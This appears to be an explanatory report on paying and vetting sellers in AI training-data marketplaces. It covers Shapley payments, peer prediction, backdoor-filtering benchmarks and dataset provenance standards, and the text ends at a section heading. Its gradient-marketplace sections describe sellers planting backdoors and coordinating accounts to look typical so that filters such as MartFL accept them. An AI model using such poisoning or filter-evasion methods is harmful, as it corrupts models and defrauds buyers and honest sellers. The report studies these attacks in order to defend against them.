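Since May 2026, developers have been able to license CGTrader's 3D models as training data only through enterprise agreements that the company negotiates, according to CGTrader's *Can my models still be licensed for AI training*. CGTrader's *General Terms and Conditions* disclaim liability for any misrepresentation or failure to disclose information about content, so a developer that needs human-made models should ask for a warranty in the agreement. Another 3D platform, Sketchfab, requires creators to tag AI-generated models that they license for reuse.

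## Can payment rules reward honest data?

A broker could try to make poisoned, mislabelled or machine-written data unprofitable by paying sellers according to how much their data improve the buyer's model. A file full of wrong labels would then earn little, even if no check detected the errors.

Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, designed a market on this principle. A buyer submits a prediction task and says how much a gain in accuracy is worth, for example $1,000 for each percentage point. The marketplace trains a model on the sellers' data, gives the buyer the model's predictions, and charges only for the improvement. The buyer never receives the data, so sellers don't have to worry that the buyer will copy it. The marketplace then has to divide the money among the sellers.

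### The Shapley value

Removing a seller's data and seeing how far accuracy falls can't reliably measure the seller's contribution when sellers' data overlap. If two vendors sell identical files, removing either vendor's copy leaves accuracy unchanged, so both would earn zero even if the buyer needed the data.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this problem. Imagine the sellers joining one at a time, and credit each with the accuracy they add on arrival. A seller's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders:

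*φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]*

Here *v* is the accuracy gain from a group's pooled data, *n* is the number of sellers, and the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out seller *i*. The fraction with factorials is the share of orderings of the sellers in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

Suppose vendors A and B both sell Python problems, and vendor C sells database problems. A's or B's data alone would raise accuracy by 6 points, but together they would raise it by only 9 because the two datasets overlap. C's data would add 3 points whatever else the buyer has.

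| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Average | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 |

At $1,000 a point, the buyer pays $12,000. A and B get $4,500 each, and C gets $3,000. The Shapley value is the only rule that pays out the whole sum, pays equal contributors equally, pays nothing to a seller who adds nothing, and gives each seller the same total whether the marketplace settles two tasks separately or together.

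An exact calculation requires training a separate model on each combination of sellers, which means seven models for three sellers and more than a million for 20. Agarwal and colleagues therefore estimate the values by randomly sampling orderings of the sellers.

### Copies and false names

If A lists a second copy of its file under another name, the copy adds nothing to the model, and the buyer still pays $12,000. B's payment falls to $4,000, however, because B arrives before both of A's listings in only a third of the orders, whereas it arrived before A's single listing in half. A's two listings earn $5,000 between them, and the extra $500 comes from B. C loses nothing because its data don't overlap with A's. With nine copies in addition to the original, A would earn about $5,730.

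Computer scientists use the term Sybil identities for accounts that pose as independent sellers but are run by one party. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proved that selling a copy of the same data under a second name never lowers the seller's total Shapley payment, as long as data have diminishing returns and copies add nothing to the model. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) found that, with a model that recognises digits, one party's combined payment rose as it added copies, while the honest party's fell.

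Other rules remove the profit from copying but cause new problems. The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, averages what a seller's data adds to every possible group of other sellers, giving each group equal weight. Under this rule, A would earn $4,500 with or without one copy, and would earn less with further copies. But the first copy would cut B's payment from $4,500 to $3,750, so A could hurt a competitor without losing money. The rule would also leave $750 unassigned to any seller.

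Agarwal and colleagues instead reduce the payment to any seller whose data resemble someone else's. In their example, two sellers have identical data and one makes a copy. Under the ordinary Shapley value, the copier's share of the revenue would rise from 50% to 67%. With the penalty, it falls from 18% to 9%. However, both sellers start at 18% instead of 50% merely because their data are alike, and the copying reduces the honest seller's share to less than 5%. They prove that if sellers are anonymous, no payment rule can resist copying and also meet all the Shapley conditions, which include paying out all the revenue, so a marketplace must know who its sellers are to achieve both.

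### Paying for performance on a hidden test

Payment by contribution also depends on what the marketplace measures. A backdoored file can score as well as a clean one, and a chatbot's correct answers can score as well as an expert's. These rules therefore work best against data that make the model worse at the tested task, such as wrong labels. Sellers who know the test questions can also drop any data that don't help the model answer them.

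Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, keep the test data hidden and pay sellers according to the probability the trained model gives to the right answers, rather than the number it gets right. This discourages padding, because a seller who submits every item three times makes the model too confident, and the rule penalises a confident model heavily when it is wrong. They prove that a seller expects to earn the most from honest data, even when the marketplace divides the money by Shapley values.

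The proof holds only under demanding conditions. Everyone must agree on a Bayesian model, which starts from stated probabilities and updates them as data arrive, and the test data must come from the process that this model describes. Each seller must believe that the others are honest, and no seller may submit data under several names (Sybil identities). Sim and colleagues leave models trained in other ways, such as language models, to future work.

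In the main tests, which had three sellers, honest data earned more than any of five kinds of cheating, including mislabelling and padding. But when the test answers contained enough errors, a seller could earn more by withholding half of their data or adding mistakes. In one test, padding earned as much as honesty when payments were capped, and any buyer with a budget needs a cap.

### Peer prediction

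A buyer with no test data can use peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005. It pays each seller according to how well their data agree statistically with other sellers' data.

Raw agreement can mislead, so many peer prediction rules pay for mutual information, which measures how much one person's answers help to predict another's. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) gives the example of hospitals that label medical images, where each hospital's payment depends on the mutual information between its labels and another hospital's.

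Suppose half of a set of programming answers are correct, and two labellers each judge 90% of them correctly, making mistakes independently. Their labels share about 0.32 bits of information per answer. If one labeller starts guessing on half the answers, this falls to about 0.075 bits, which cuts her pay by roughly three-quarters. If she marks everything "correct", it falls to zero. She can't raise her pay by altering her labels, because altering them without learning anything new can't add information. She could reverse every label and earn the same, since reversed labels predict the other labeller's equally well, but a buyer would notice after checking a few.

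Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, extended the method from labels to whole datasets. Suppose the buyer wants to learn some unknown fact *θ*, such as which of two drugs works better. Their rule compares one seller's data, *D₁*, with everyone else's, *D₂*:

*score = Σ p(θ | D₁) × p(θ | D₂) / p(θ)*

The sum runs over the possible values of *θ*, and *p(θ)* is the probability of each before anyone sees the data. If the two drugs start out equally likely to be better and both datasets give the first one an 80% chance, the score is (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) / 0.5, or 1.36. If the datasets point to different drugs with equal strength, the score is 0.64, and data that carry no information score 1.

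Payment depends on the logarithm of this score, so a seller who exaggerates can expect to earn less. Suppose the other sellers' data will show which drug is better, and one seller's own data give the first drug an 80% chance. If she reports her data honestly, she can expect a logarithm of about 0.19. If she pads them until they give the first drug a 99% chance, she can expect about −0.24, because she loses so much when the second drug turns out to be better.

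Chen and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no seller can expect to gain by being the only one to cheat, under four conditions:

1. The other sellers submit their true data.
2. The datasets are related only through *θ*.
3. Everyone accepts the same starting probabilities and the same model of how the data arise.
4. The buyer can verify identities, so each seller submits one dataset and gets one payment.

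Undisclosed synthetic data can violate the second condition. Contractors who paste answers from the same chatbot will share its mistakes, so their data will match because of the chatbot's habits as well as because of the truth. An honest expert who disagrees with them could earn less than they do.

The guarantee is also weak enough that a flat fee would satisfy it, because the seller would gain nothing by cheating. Chen and colleagues add a stronger property for some kinds of data, under which a seller expects to lose money if her changes alter what her data imply about *θ*. She loses nothing by making changes that don't alter this, which could include having a chatbot write the text.

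Practical rules need many questions as well as honest peers. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) notes that one well-known rule guarantees honesty only with an infinite number of questions, because estimates from a finite number are biased. *Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information* (2024) describes the calculation for whole datasets as a complex integral. According to *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026), few rules have good incentives without assumptions about how participants' information is related.

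Sim and colleagues offer a compromise for buyers without test data. The marketplace holds back part of each seller's data and uses it to test the other sellers. It never pays sellers for doing well on their own held-back data, since they could easily make the rest of their data match it. But in some experiments, a seller who submitted mislabelled data lowered the honest sellers' pay, because the marketplace was testing them against the wrong labels.

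### Selling updates instead of records

Privacy law can stop a hospital from selling its patients' records, but the hospital may still be able to sell model updates. The buyer sends the hospital a model, and the hospital uses its own records to compute how the model's parameters should change. It returns only those changes, called gradients. Training a shared model from such updates is known as federated learning.

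Partners who know each other already train models together on private data. In the MELLODDY project, ten pharmaceutical companies did this with their libraries of chemical compounds, and four UK hospital groups developed a COVID-19 screening test in a similar way. These groups share costs by agreement. No marketplace that pays sellers for gradients operates at scale.

*Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Gradient Data Marketplaces* (Song, Galhotra and Mehnaz, 2025; revised 2026) simulates such a market. By default, the broker filters the updates and pays the same amount for each one it accepts. The paper distinguishes two goals that earlier research had mostly treated as one. Model integrity means that the trained model works well and has no backdoor. Mechanism integrity means that the money goes to the sellers whose data helped. A filter can reduce an attacker's influence on the model to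 almost nothing while the broker still pays the attacker in full. It can also protect the model by rejecting half of the honest updates, whose sellers then earn nothing.

The default test had ten sellers, three of whom poisoned half of their data to plant a backdoor. The buyer had its own data, equal to 10% of all the training data and well matched to the task. The researchers compared plain averaging with 11 robust methods on five datasets: photographs, handwritten characters, written questions, hospital discharge records and shopping records.

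Six of the 11 methods trim or reweight the numbers inside the updates but never reject a seller, so every attacker gets paid. The table gives results for the other five on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. FLTrust compares each update with one computed from the buyer's own data. MartFL, a method designed for data marketplaces and introduced in *martFL* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023), looks for clusters among the sellers' updates.

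| Method | Model accuracy | Backdoor success | Honest sellers accepted | Malicious sellers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 46.3% | 79.8% | 100% | 100% |
| FLTrust | 48.4% | 79.8% | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| DeepSight | 46.9% | 78.9% | 95.3% | 92.8% |
| MartFL | 46.9% | 74.9% | 62.5% | 42.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 19.1% | 90.7% | 17.7% | 58.6% |
| Bulyan | 10.7% | 33.0% | 72.4% | 97.8% |

FLTrust produced the most accurate model but accepted about 96% of malicious sellers. MartFL rejected 37.5% of honest sellers, and the backdoor still worked about three-quarters of the time. Multi-Krum accepted malicious sellers more than three times as often as honest ones. Song and colleagues also tried stricter settings. With ten sellers on CIFAR-100, no setting they tested kept malicious acceptance at or below 20% while reaching at least 40% accuracy, although plain averaging reached 46% accuracy.

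Results on other datasets were less bleak. Multi-Krum accepted no malicious sellers on the handwritten characters or the hospital records, and the backdoor worked at most 5.3% of the time. But it also rejected 57% of the honest sellers on both. On the handwritten characters, the buyer's model was 88% accurate, compared with 89% under plain averaging, so the harm fell almost entirely on the honest sellers who went unpaid. On the hospital records, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 49.5%. On the shopping records, MartFL accepted 92% of honest sellers and only 5% of malicious ones, but accuracy fell from 49% to 21%.

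The number of sellers also matters. With 100 sellers on CIFAR-100, MartFL accepted 80% of honest sellers and 12% of malicious ones and reached 44.5% accuracy, which met the target that no method reached with ten sellers. Song and colleagues still count this as a failure, because the average number of paid attackers rose from 1.3 to 3.6 per round and the backdoor worked 33% of the time. But if the broker pays the same amount for every accepted update, the attackers' share of the money falls from about 22% with ten sellers to 6% with 100. This gives buyers who mainly worry about wasting money some reason to prefer a larger market, though buyers who fear backdoors should not trust the filter.

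### Why filters pay the wrong sellers

Most of these filters treat unusual updates as suspicious. A clinic with unusual patients will therefore look suspicious, even though its data may be exactly what the buyer lacks. Malicious sellers can also make their updates look typical. When several accounts coordinated to do this against MartFL, it accepted 80% of their updates, or 98% if they knew exactly what a typical honest update looked like. A single seller who learned from earlier acceptances and rejections got about 60% of its updates accepted, and made up for its early losses after about 31 rounds.

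Paying by measured contribution did not solve the problem. Among the sellers that MartFL accepted, the malicious ones received 49% of the total estimated Shapley value, although they were three of the ten sellers in the market. The Banzhaf value gave a similar split. Song and colleagues also tried paying sellers in proportion to their FLTrust trust scores. Attackers then got 24.6% of the money, a little less than their 30% share of the sellers. Any threshold strict enough to exclude them also excluded the honest sellers, and the model learned nothing.

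Unpaid sellers may also leave, as the owners of better cars do in Akerlof's market. In a simulation of five successive tasks under MartFL, only attackers remained when honest sellers quit after two unpaid rounds. When honest sellers waited for five unpaid rounds before quitting, five of the seven stayed. The attackers never quit, whatever they earned, so the simulation may overstate the decline.

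Honest sellers who protect their patients' privacy do worse still. Updates can reveal information about patient records, so a careful hospital adds random noise to them. The filters treat this noise as contamination. At the strictest privacy setting tested, FLTrust's acceptance of honest sellers fell from 99.7% to 51%, and MartFL's fell from 64% to 37%. MartFL's acceptance of malicious sellers, who added no noise, rose from about 42% to 67%, because they were harder to detect among the more scattered honest updates.

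### Cheating buyers and secure hardware

Buyers can cheat too. FLTrust relies on a reference update that the buyer supplies and can distort. A dishonest buyer might do this to favour a seller it secretly owns and so get its payments back, or to pay fewer sellers. In the benchmark, such a buyer got its favoured seller accepted every time, while acceptance of the others fell to between 40% and 70%. The same attack failed against MartFL because it decides mainly by comparing sellers' updates with each other.

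An honest buyer can still supply a bad reference by accident. When the buyer's data were badly unrepresentative of the task, models trained under both FLTrust and MartFL did no better than guessing in seven of ten runs.

Secure hardware does not prevent these attacks, because they corrupt the data a program receives. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it ran, so a broker could use one to show sellers that it applied the promised filter. But if a clinic invents patient records, or a buyer supplies a distorted reference, the hardware will process them correctly and the resulting payment will still be wrong.

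### Designs that claim to be robust

*martFL* reports better results for its own design than the benchmark does. In tests on four image and text datasets, Li and colleagues found that it improved accuracy by up to 25% over methods that rely on the buyer's data, cut the cost of data by up to 64%, and resisted Sybil attacks. Sellers can submit anything, and the buyer's own data may be biased or amount to only about 1% of what the sellers hold. The buyer must follow the protocol but may want to underpay. To prevent that, the buyer commits to a weight for each seller before it receives the readable updates, then publishes a cryptographic proof that it used those weights. Sellers can then claim payment according to their weights. However, the proof doesn't prevent a high weight from going to a seller who has learned to look typical.

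*D2M* (Srivastava, Jain and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that honesty is the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice for each participant whatever the others do. In its design, buyers place bids on a blockchain, a shared ledger that also holds the winner's payment. Sellers compute updates from their own data, and a separate network of computers combines them. Each round, the system samples sellers according to how useful their past updates were, then keeps the one update closest to the others. The network's operators get 30% of the bid, and the sellers share the other 70%.

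The proof covers only a narrow kind of cheating, in which a seller submits poor data and bribes the operators to overstate its quality. Cheating gains the seller nothing if the bribes cost at least as much as the overstatement would earn. If cheating would bring in an extra $2,000 and there are 50 operators to bribe, each must demand at least $40. The paper assumes that this condition holds. It does not consider sellers who profit from damaging the model. It also leaves out collusion by buyers on the grounds that they benefit from good data, which overlooks buyers who secretly own a seller.

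| | Li and colleagues | Srivastava and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How sellers may cheat | Submit any update, or use several accounts | Submit poor data and bribe operators | Plant backdoors and coordinate accounts |
| How buyers may cheat | Try to underpay | Flood the auction with bids | Distort the reference update |
| What the tests measure | Accuracy, attack success and cost | Accuracy and running time | These, and which sellers get accepted |

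D2M's tests also involved a different attacker. Between 20% and 50% of the network's computers returned random or outdated results, and accuracy fell by less than 3% when no more than 30% did so. With honest computers, accuracy reached 98.75% on handwritten digits and 56.5% on CIFAR-10, a simpler relative of CIFAR-100. These results provide little evidence about whether attackers would get paid. According to the paper, pay reflects data quality, but its published algorithm credits a seller each time the system samples them, even if it then discards their update.

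Song and colleagues suggest relying less on filters and more on deposits. A seller would post collateral in proportion to the size of its claimed dataset and lose it if a later audit found manipulation. Suppose a clinic earns $1,000 for an update that costs $800 to produce honestly and nothing to fabricate. If audits catch only 5% of fabrications, the deposit has to be at least $15,000 before honest work pays as well as fabrication. A small clinic may not have that much, and false alarms would cost honest clinics money.

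## What do dataset documentation and provenance standards establish?

A seller can lose a deposit for a false claim only if someone recorded the claim. Documentation standards set out what a dataset's maker should record, such as who produced the data, how, and why. Most leave the buyer to check whether that information is true.

### Datasheets and data cards

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that datasets come with a datasheet, like the specification sheets supplied with electronic components. A datasheet has more than fifty questions about a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. The dataset's creators answer in prose, so software can't easily compare datasheets, and no one is assigned to check the answers. Gebru and colleagues wrote that datasheets are not intended to prove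 what a dataset contains or to track provenance or versions. For creators, the main purpose is to make them think about what they are doing.

Dataset documentation could prevent some honest mistakes, such as confusion over undefined categories like those in the scanned documents Larson and Leach audited. It would not stop someone from deliberately poisoning the data. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) argues that datasheets need only a few more questions to cover security well, but an attacker can answer those questions too.

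Long forms also take a lot of work. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) produced full datasheets for three popular datasets, then switched to a much shorter format because full datasheets did not scale. In 2022, Mahima Pushkarna and colleagues proposed data cards, a related format for the teams that work with a dataset. Hugging Face's version, the Dataset Card, combines the uploader's text with machine-readable tags.

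*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that registries require a datasheet before admitting a training dataset. A broker could easily enforce this rule, but it would only ensure that each dataset has a datasheet.

### Croissant and PROV

Croissant is a machine-readable format that the MLCommons consortium maintains for describing datasets. The original paper, *Croissant* (2024), divides a description into four layers: general information, the files, the structure of the records inside them, and what the records mean for machine learning.

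Version 1.1 of MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification*, published in January 2026, requires every dataset description to include a name, a summary, a licence, a creator, a publication date, a web address and a list of files. It strongly recommends, but does not require, a cryptographic hash for each file in a versioned dataset. A buyer's software can use the hash to confirm that a downloaded file is the one in the description, which exposes a swapped file unless the attacker can also edit the description. MLCommons advises against hashes for files that are still being updated, so live data lack this protection.

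A description can pass a software format check even if its contents are wrong. The specification's first example lists 32-character codes for two files and labels them SHA-256 hashes, which have 64 characters. The error is harmless in an illustration, but in a real listing no file could match those codes.

The main addition in version 1.1 is an optional provenance record, which uses the PROV model from the W3C, the web's main standards body. PROV provides a vocabulary for describing history rather than a fixed set of questions. It has three basic parts: entities, such as files; activities, which use or produce entities; and agents, the people, organisations or programs responsible. A PROV record of the coding dataset might show that reviewer 17 (an agent) carried out the January review (an activity), which used the answers file and produced the labels file (both entities). Software can write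 such records automatically as it processes data.

Croissant can attach this history to a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value. One of MLCommons' examples credits a column of labels to a program called SyntheticDataGenerator-v1.2. Another credits each label to its own annotator. A vendor could use this format to supply the worker IDs that a buyer's reliability model needs.

Basic Croissant metadata is widespread. MLCommons (2026) counted 700,000 datasets with it, and the Open Data Institute, which helped write version 1.1, reports more than 800,000 on Hugging Face alone. But a repository can generate this metadata from an existing data card without any new work by the uploader. Both organisations also gave their figures when they announced version 1.1, which was too early to show how many uploaders would fill in its provenance fields. Common Crawl, a non-profit whose archive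 of web pages is a common source of training text, is an early adopter of version 1.1.

### Standards written by data buyers

The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, proposed eight provenance standards in November 2023. Nineteen companies, including IBM, Pfizer and Walmart, took part. Bobbitt's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the areas the standards cover: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy, recency, the type of data and how it was generated, intended use, and restrictions. The supplier fills in the fields, and software can read them.

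IBM, which led the testing, asked its own dataset developers and researchers to describe several kinds of dataset, then had its AI ethics staff review the answers for completeness and accuracy. OASIS's *Call for Participation* cites IBM results in which clearing a dataset for use took 58% less time for third-party data and 62% less for IBM's own. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) attributes part of the improvement to other changes in its technology and procedures. Faster approval is also not evidence that IBM caught more bad data. IBM noted that public provenance information can be wrong or missing, so its staff have to follow up by hand.

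OASIS, an industry standards body, took over the work in 2025 and planned to publish a final standard late that year, but the first draft came in May 2026. Bobbitt (2026), in *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0*, asked the committee's eight voting members to approve the draft and open a 30-day public review. Six voted yes, all from Cisco, IBM or Blue Street Data. Universal adoption may be difficult with so few active participants, although Microsoft, Intel and Red Hat also helped to propose the committee.

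The committee's plan focuses on tags for databases, tables and columns, which suits a bank that wants to know which columns hold personal data. Such tags are less useful for the coding dataset, because a dishonest contractor's answers are scattered across rows in a column that other people also filled.

### Content credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a standard for individual files, such as photographs. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, whose version 2.3 dates from December 2025, works as follows:

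1. A camera or editing program collects statements about the file, such as which device took the photograph and what edits followed.
2. It adds hashes that tie the statements to the file.
3. It signs the whole package with a key that identifies the signer.
4. Anyone who receives the file can check the signature and the hashes.

The check shows who signed the statements and whether anyone has changed them since. It doesn't show that they were true, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out. C2PA's principles also rule out judging whether a file's provenance is good or bad. An attacker can strip the credentials and sign new ones with different statements. Changes to the file itself can also go undetected. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a credential can exclude part of the file from the hash, and the standard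 does not guarantee that changes there will be detected.

C2PA (2026) reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of the standard. Since late 2025 it has run a programme that tests whether products implement the standard correctly. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* reports that Google's Pixel 10 is the first device to reach the programme's highest level. The tests don't check whether what a phone photographs is genuine, so someone could photograph a screen showing an AI-generated image and get a valid credential from the camera.

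Content credentials could still help a buyer of photographs, who could make fabrication slower and more expensive by insisting on files signed by a camera. The credentials would help less with the coding dataset. Version 2.3 added support for plain text files, but a signature from a text editor can't show whether the person typing was copying from a chatbot.

The table compares the instruments.

| Instrument | What it records | Who fills it in | Can software read it? | What gets checked |
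|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Answers to more than fifty questions | The dataset's creators | No | Nothing, unless a buyer looks |
| Data card | A summary of contents, origin and uses | Creators or uploaders | Partly | Nothing, unless a buyer looks |
| Croissant | Licence, creator, files and structure, with optional hashes and provenance | Repositories and uploaders | Yes | The format, and any hashes |
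| Data & Trust Alliance standards | Source, lineage, rights, privacy, uses | The supplier | Yes | Whatever the buyer's staff review |
| PROV | Which people and steps produced which files | Usually software | Yes | The format |
| Content credentials | The origin and edits of one file | Cameras and editing programs | Yes | The signature, and most of the file |

### A record for one dataset

Suppose an invented vendor, Quillmoor Data, sells the coding dataset through an exchange and supplies this record.

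| Field | Entry | Who can verify it | Fault it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Quillmoor Data Ltd | Broker, from company and bank records | All three |
| File hash | 9f3c…e21a | Buyer | Poisoning after listing |
| Date listed | 3 March 2026 | Broker | None |
| Number of items | 10,000 | Buyer | None |
| Source | 50 contractors hired by Quillmoor | Seller's word | Poisoning |
| Derived from | No earlier dataset | Seller's word | All three |
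| How generated | Contractors typed every answer, and their contracts ban AI tools | Seller's word | Undisclosed synthetic data |
| Labelling | A second contractor marked each answer correct or incorrect | Seller's word | Mislabelling |
| Known errors | About 2% of the marks are wrong | Buyer, by testing a sample | Mislabelling |
| Intended use | Fine-tuning models that write code | Seller's word | None |
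| Licence | The buyer may train commercial models | Seller's word | None |

Seven of the fields are relevant to a fault, and four of those depend on the seller's word. The buyer can read the licence but can't tell from it whether Quillmoor had the right to grant one. The buyer might find the same answers in a public collection and so disprove the claim that the data come from no earlier dataset, but can't confirm that claim.

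The error rate is the most useful entry because the buyer can test it. If the claim is true, a random sample of 500 answers should contain about ten wrong marks, and the chance of finding 20 or more is below 1%. A buyer who finds 40 has good grounds to demand a refund. If Quillmoor had written only that its labels were "high quality", the buyer would have nothing definite to test.

The markings depend on the broker. If the contractors had worked in a labelling company's own software, that company could check the source and labelling entries against its logs. If it had also recorded the sessions, it could check how the answers were generated.

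Every entry could also be true while the dataset had all three faults. One of the 50 contractors could be a poisoner, and the hash would still match because the poison was in the file before anyone computed the hash. An answer's author and reviewer could rely on the same outdated manual, so the reviewer would miss the author's mistake. If Quillmoor's auditors also used that manual, the 2% estimate would not include such mistakes. A contractor could type out a chatbot's answer word for word, despite the contract. Op4G could likewise have stated truthfully that people had filled in many of its fabricated surveys.

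Disclosing synthetic data honestly requires different documentation fields. The UK Data Service advises people who deposit synthetic data to document the data's sources, methods and known limitations. A buyer could use these details to decide whether the data suit their purpose. But the guidance is for people who have already decided to disclose that their data are synthetic.

### What audits of documentation have found

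The best-known audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, examined the licences of 1,858 text datasets in 44 collections of fine-tuning data. Legal and AI experts traced the datasets to their sources and compared the original licences with the labels on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and the error rate was above 50%. The wrong labels were often more permissive than the creators had intended. Tracing the original licences reduced the share of datasets with no known licence to about 30%.

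A wrong licence doesn't corrupt a model, so these figures don't measure any of the three faults. They are still a bad sign for the other fields, because a licence is among the easiest facts to record. The uploader can often copy it from the creator's own page, but has nowhere to look up how carefully a contractor worked.

The group's follow-up at the end of 2024 covered more kinds of data, examining nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the source content carried restrictions on commercial use. A label can therefore match the dataset's own licence and still mislead a buyer about restrictions on the source content. The group also reviewed existing documentation standards in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024). *Sovereign Context Protocol* (2026) summarises that paper as arguing for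 a comprehensive framework for data transparency.

Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, looked at a wider range of fields. They took 25 popular datasets from each of four repositories (Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository) and recorded which information appeared on the page where users download the data. The study first appeared in 2023, so some of those pages have probably changed.

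| Information | Share of datasets that had it |
|---|---|
| Tasks the dataset has been used for | 95% |
| Description of the items | 92% |
| Licence and terms of use | 79% |
| How the data were collected | 53% |
| How the data were sampled, cleaned or labelled | 39% |
| When the data were collected | 19% |
| Who collected the data, and their pay | 8% |
| A list of corrections | 0% |

The pages were most helpful on how to use the data and least helpful on how it was made. The rarest fields were the ones an investigator would need to find the cause of a fault. Without a list of corrections, users may not learn of a fault that someone else has already found.

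Repositories strongly influence what uploaders write. All the OpenML and UC Irvine datasets had licence information, compared with 48% on Hugging Face. Rondina and colleagues attribute such gaps to the repositories' forms, since a field that a site builds into its pages usually gets filled in. But they checked only whether the information was present, and the licence audit shows that a completed field can still be wrong.

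More recent studies find a similar pattern. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) found that data cards were much more complete than model cards, which document trained models. Their technical sections were the fullest, while privacy, legal matters and limitations got little attention. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated bills of materials, machine-readable lists of components, for about 98,000 Hugging Face models. About 39% of these lists had any information about datasets. The share was 65% for models that cited a research paper and 35% for the rest, which suggests that academic habits account for some of the better records. The overall 39% is far above the 7.1% in the earlier, larger study of Hugging Face models, perhaps because the smaller sample contained better-documented models.

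### What an unchecked record is worth

A record can be useful even if nobody checks it at the time of sale, because a lie in it can be traced to whoever made it. The CDP Institute notes that the issuer and source fields in the Data & Trust Alliance standards identify the legal entity responsible for creating the data. A buyer who finds chatbot answers in a dataset can demand compensation if they have a written claim that no one used AI, but may have no grounds for complaint if the dataset has no stated origin.

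The earlier vendor risked only a refund on a $50,000 dataset, so hiding a fault paid as long as the chance of discovery was below 40%. If the buyer could also claim $100,000 in damages for a false written statement, that threshold would fall to about 13%. The record increases the penalty but does not make discovery more likely, so it has little effect on a vendor who is confident that nobody will find out, or one who words the record as carefully as Quillmoor did.

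Records also help with recalls. If a repository finds poisoned data in a dataset, it can use the "derived from" links to warn the owners of datasets built from it. The warning can follow only the links that people have recorded. If half of all developers name their sources, the warning will reach half the datasets built directly on the bad one, but only a quarter of those a step further away. Recording seems much rarer than that, judging by how few datasets the earlier supply-chain study could link to any other.

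The third benefit is search. A developer can use machine-readable fields to find every dataset described as containing human-written Python, then inspect only a short list. If nobody has checked those descriptions, the accuracy of the results depends on the sellers' honesty.

The main objection is that people may trust a completed form more than they should. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* reports that advocates of C2PA have sometimes overstated what the technology does, and warns that the public and policymakers may trust its signals too much. Mano and colleagues argue that PROV, datasheets and signatures do not establish who verifies a claim, who guarantees it, or who is responsible when it turns out to be false.

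Forms that nobody checks can also put honest vendors at a disadvantage. Suppose one vendor admits that up to 5% of its answers may come from chatbots, while a competitor with worse controls enters "none". A buyer comparing the two records will prefer the competitor. The honest vendor may then start entering "none" too, and the field will no longer help buyers tell the two vendors apart.

A broker can reduce this risk without verifying everything. It could show beside each field whether the buyer, the broker or nobody can confirm it, and audit a random sample of the claims that only the seller can vouch for. It could also ask more specific questions. After its trial, IBM recommended that suppliers name the tools they had used to protect privacy instead of stating whether the data were anonymised, which required a difficult legal judgement. Similarly, instead of asking sellers whether their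 contractors used AI, a broker could ask what software recorded the work, who holds the recordings, and whether the broker may see ten sessions of its own choosing.

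## Which software supply-chain protections carry over to datasets?

Software developers also rely on strangers' work when they build programs from packages, which are ready-made pieces of code downloaded from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Attackers have been slipping malicious code into packages for years, and engineers have built tools in response that tie a file to its maker and reveal later changes. Most of these tools work on any kind of file, so a broker could use them on datasets with little adaptation.

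### Hashes, signatures and public logs

Quillmoor Data, the invented vendor, supplied a hash with its dataset, and a buyer can use it to detect later changes to the file. But an attacker who can replace the file on a website can often replace the hash beside it too.

Quillmoor can prevent this by digitally signing the hash with a private key, which it keeps secret. Buyers check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved this exact file. A thief with the key could approve any file, so the free signing service Sigstore replaces long-lived keys with short-lived certificates that name the signer's account or automated workflow.

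Quillmoor could still put valid signatures on two versions, a clean one for the exchange's inspector and one padded with chatbot answers for the buyer. A transparency log makes this trick riskier. Anyone can read the log, and new entries can be added, but nobody can edit old ones unnoticed because the hashes of all the entries are combined, pair by pair, into one summary hash. Checking that an entry is in a log of a million takes only about 20 hashes. If the inspector and the buyer both compare their copies with the same log entry, they will discover the switch. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests that developers log the hashes of their training datasets before training starts, so that nobody can rewrite the record later.

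### Attestations and bills of materials

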